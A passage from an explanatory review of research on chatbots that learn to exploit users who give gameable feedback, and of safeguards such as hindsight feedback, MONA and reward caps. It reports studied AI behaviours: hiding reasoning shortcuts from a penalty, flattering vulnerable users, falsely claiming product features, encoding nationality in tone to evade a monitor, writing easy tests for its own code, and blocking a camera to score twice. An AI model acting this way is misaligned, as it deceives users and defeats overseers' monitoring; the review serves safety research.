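The training method can push the model further still because it also makes the lowest-rated replies less likely. With these users, those replies are firm warnings, which pass the filter easily. Training against the vetoed replies could have counteracted this, but three of the four versions discard them. The fourth version is therefore the most promising in theory, but it can still only train against harm that the judge recognizes.

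Training against a detector can also teach a model to hide what it does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A newer method keeps the bad examples and changes the instructions that accompany them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds an instruction to misbehave during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model learns to misbehave only when told to. The method worked better with instructions that elicited more of the bad behavior before training. In a test of sycophancy, instructions that did not make the model more sycophantic beforehand gave no protection.

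A developer could try this on user feedback by inserting an instruction to flatter the user into each stored conversation before training on it. However, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that a model trained with a related technique misbehaved more when its prompt resembled the training instruction. Its misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, the idea behind the training cue. That would be a serious weakness with user feedback, because a user who begs for reassurance may write something similar to the instruction to flatter. Neither experiment used ratings from users.

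### Why standard tests missed the harm

To test whether feedback gaming can be detected, Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots on three public benchmarks. The first measures whether the model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether the model's comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions become kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The third measures how often the model completes unfinished sentences with something toxic.

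Even the most harmful chatbots often scored about the same on benchmarks as the original model. For the therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, there was no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the chatbot continued to harm therapy users, so a developer who relied on the scores would have wrongly concluded that the safeguard had worked.

Some of the chatbots' habits carried over to other tasks in the study. But a chatbot that has learned to react to signs of dependence in a user's notes is unlikely to behave unusually on a quiz question, which contains no such signs. A test therefore needs the kinds of input on which the model was rewarded, including the stored notes, the tools and the users' way of writing. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also supports testing this way, because it found that a ranking of leading models by how much they manipulate on one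 task does not hold on others.

Even with the right inputs, a tester who looks only at averages can miss harm to a small minority of users. Someone has to read the harmful conversations and notice what the users in them have in common. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged conversations from the training inputs, which usually only the developer can do. A language model can help flag conversations, but GPT-4o-mini was much better at recognizing open encouragement and extreme political agreement than subtle steering.

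### Predicting which models will learn to exploit users

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether a model's size or benchmark scores could predict the problem before training. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the settings from the Williams experiments. In each setting, half of the simulated users were gameable. For each model, they measured how much more harmful it became with gameable users than with the rest.

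The table shows rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative number means that models with more of the quality in the column heading exploited gameable users less.

| Setting | Model size | Resistance to sycophancy on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 | +0.31 (could be chance) |
| Advice on risky acts | +0.81 | −0.87 |
| Politics | +0.72 | −0.57 (could be chance) |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting and more dangerous in the other two. The therapy prompt cast the model as a therapist and explicitly described some users as easily influenced, and larger models responded with more care. In the risky-advice setting, the model had to recognize gameable users by their validation-seeking writing style, which larger models did better. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the risky-advice chatbot a therapist's role, model size no longer predicted exploitation. The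 results came close to those in the therapy setting only when they also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style.

Most of the seven safety benchmarks predicted little about how models would behave after training. Resistance to sycophancy was a useful predictor mainly where the exploit was to infer what the user wanted to hear. The models' early replies were no better as predictors. Three Qwen models treated gameable users and other users alike before training, but the largest ended up exploiting gameable users more than the other two did.

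Safety training did protect against exploitation in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as exploitative as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. This result is more hopeful than the earlier one, and the training method may explain part of the difference. Williams and colleagues selected the highest- and lowest-rated conversations out of 160, so one unusual reply could have a large effect. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so if none of the five encouraged smoking, training could not reinforce that behavior.

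The protection may not last through longer training, though, because a rare harmful reply would have more chances to appear. Each run used only 600 training messages, far fewer than a company collects in a day. The users were again simulated, and a second language model's judgments often differed from the simulated ratings.

### Collecting feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to correct the feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects feedback only after the person has seen what the advice led to. Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical, so a language model simulates the outcome. In the booking example, the user would give a rating after seeing a simulation of what happens at the airport.

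An immediate rating reflects what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot's reply can change that expectation. A hindsight rating reflects a simulated outcome, generated without reference to the chatbot's claims. The simulation may be wrong, but exaggerated claims can't bias it in the chatbot's favour, so they don't improve the hindsight rating.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which of three products has it. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the feature has a utility of −1. A suitable purchase scores

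utility = lowest price of a suitable product ÷ price paid

so a customer who pays $500 when a suitable set costs $400 scores 0.8.

Simulated customers supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training but utility fell below zero, because the assistant learned to claim features that products didn't have. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and utility rose. In simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice, immediate ratings also reduced utility, and hindsight ratings improved it.

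The team then had 200 people try assistants trained with each method. The participants' ratings were not used for training.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

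The first row shows that people rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A company that ran an A/B test comparing thumbs up at the end of the chat would therefore have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

This is the best evidence from human participants for any of the safeguards, but the study's setting suited the method. The researchers told participants what they needed, showed them replies that the trained models had generated in advance, and knew for certain whether a product had the feature. For many of the false beliefs that real users rewarded in conversations with Claude, there is no similar point at which the user learns that the belief was false. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

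Hindsight feedback also fails when the chatbot has changed the person giving it. The feedback would then reward the change, as happened in the toy examples where a system optimized for a person's final preferences.

### Short horizons with approval

Waiting for outcomes is exactly what Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, advise against for very capable future systems. They worry about strategies in which one step sets up a reward for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize

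reward now + expected later rewards

while their method, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximizes

reward now + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without watching what it leads to. The system can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten versions which to accept. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor detected almost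 none of this. With MONA, the rewriting step was not rewarded for the later decision, and changing the nationality no longer changed the outcome.

MONA also prevented a coding model from writing easy tests for its own programs and stopped a simulated agent from blocking a camera to score twice. None of the experiments involved users.

The method's main limitation for chatbots is that it does not prevent tricks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and a false flight confirmation is another, since a single reply earns the rating. The method would be more relevant to a companion chatbot that spent weeks making a user dependent because dependent users give better ratings later. Even then, the user could not be the only source of approval, because the chatbot would still have an incentive to flatter them. The developer would also have to keep long-term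 retention out of its launch decisions, or A/B tests could favour the same slow strategies.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback can bring multi-step tricks back. They repeated the loan experiment with approval based on what a second, unchanging model decided after reading the rewritten application, and the hidden signals returned. The objection is sound, but it depends on a flawed outcome measure, which in this case rewarded discrimination. The shopping experiment instead measured whether customers got what they needed. For current chatbots, whose known tricks mostly fit in one reply, hindsight feedback addresses the more pressing problem. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and would first increase monitoring.

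### Removing the incentive to influence the user

Optimizing over a long horizon is less dangerous if the system gains nothing by changing its users. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose marking some variables, such as a person's political views or tastes, as "delicate". The system then scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate variables had followed a default course, unaffected by that action.

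In the video app example, one gossip video gave a science lover a taste for gossip. If the default is that tastes don't change, a second gossip video still scores only 0.3 expected clicks instead of 0.8, so the recommender shows science, however far ahead it plans. If a friend later interests the user in gossip, the recommender can respond, because each new decision starts from the user's current tastes. Unlike the penalty on preference shifts described earlier, which subtracts points when the user changes, this method simply gives no credit for the change.

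The researchers tested the idea on the toy news site that Krueger and colleagues built, with 20 competing recommenders and 100 repetitions. They tried three defaults: the users' initial interests, the interests they would develop under random recommendations, and a simple rule for how interests grow. All three slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

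None of the methods tested stopped users' interests from drifting. Users on the simulated site always become more interested in what they see, so even random recommendations change them, and accurate ones change them faster because they repeat the same topics. Removing the incentive to influence users protects them only if they are stable, meaning that undirected influence rarely harms them. The researchers say that stability is hard to prove. A designer must also decide which variables are delicate, observe them at least partly, and estimate what would have happened by default, which experiments on a deployed system generally can't establish. The method has been tested only in simulation.

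The method would also suit most chatbots poorly, because they are supposed to change what people believe. Suppose a developer marked the user's belief about the flight as delicate. The chatbot would gain nothing by lying about a booking, but neither would it gain by making a real one, because a ticket improves the rating only once the user knows about it. The method fits tastes and values much better than factual beliefs.

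### Weighting and capping rewards

The simplest change to the objective is to balance user feedback against other rewards, which companies have already tried on real users. Meta combined weighted rewards for hearts, helpfulness and safety, which produced more hearts but somewhat less helpful replies. Han and colleagues found that hearts tended to agree with helpfulness and conflict with safety. Removing unsafe conversations from the data on hearts barely reduced the reward model's bias against refusals, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

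However, each of the three rewards came with its own set of messages, and the safety set consisted of attempts to provoke harmful replies. The safety reward therefore did not score the chatbot's replies when it practised on everyday messages to earn hearts. Like the safety data in the Williams experiments, this reward could teach the model to refuse dangerous requests without teaching it not to flatter.

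A developer can also leave the user's approval out of the reward. *TherapyGym* (2026) trains a therapy chatbot with simulated patients, but rewards it for clinical skill and safety. Human judges' scores for skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and their scores for safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. If a patient wants permission to drink, liking the chatbot's answer doesn't raise this reward. However, the chatbot no longer learns individual preferences, which was one of the main attractions of user feedback. Someone also has to define good practice for every subject.

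Another option is a cap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called Safe RLHF, which trains one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm. The chatbot then maximizes

expected helpfulness, provided that expected harm ≤ τ

where τ is a limit set by the developer. (A further term keeps the chatbot close to its original version.) In practice, training subtracts a multiple of the harm from the reward and raises the multiple whenever harm exceeds the limit. With fixed weights, a large enough gain in approval can outweigh any amount of harm. Under a cap it shouldn't, as long as the model that predicts harm can recognize it.

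Expected harm is still an average over users. If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot harms them in half of their conversations, the overall rate of harm is 1%, which a limit of 2% would permit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out another weakness: the usual way of adjusting the multiple guarantees the limit only on average. It proposes a fixed penalty whenever expected harm is too high, but this penalty also depends on an average over users. Some newer methods constrain the distribution of harm instead of its average, which suits this problem better.

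The cap can also apply to the user's approval. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues. Developers first train a model to maximize a reward and find the point where the reward keeps rising but an independent measure of quality starts to fall. They then train the real model only up to that point. For a chatbot, this could mean training for thumbs-up ratings only until its scores on accuracy checks begin to fall.

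If a model manipulates only the minority of users whose feedback can be gamed, average quality can keep rising while the advice those users get becomes much worse. This could hide the point at which further optimization starts to do harm. Developers could catch the problem by setting separate limits on optimization for different kinds of conversation, if they could tell which kinds to separate. The conversations where approval rises fastest would be a sensible place to start. Nobody appears to have tested such limits on ratings from a live product.
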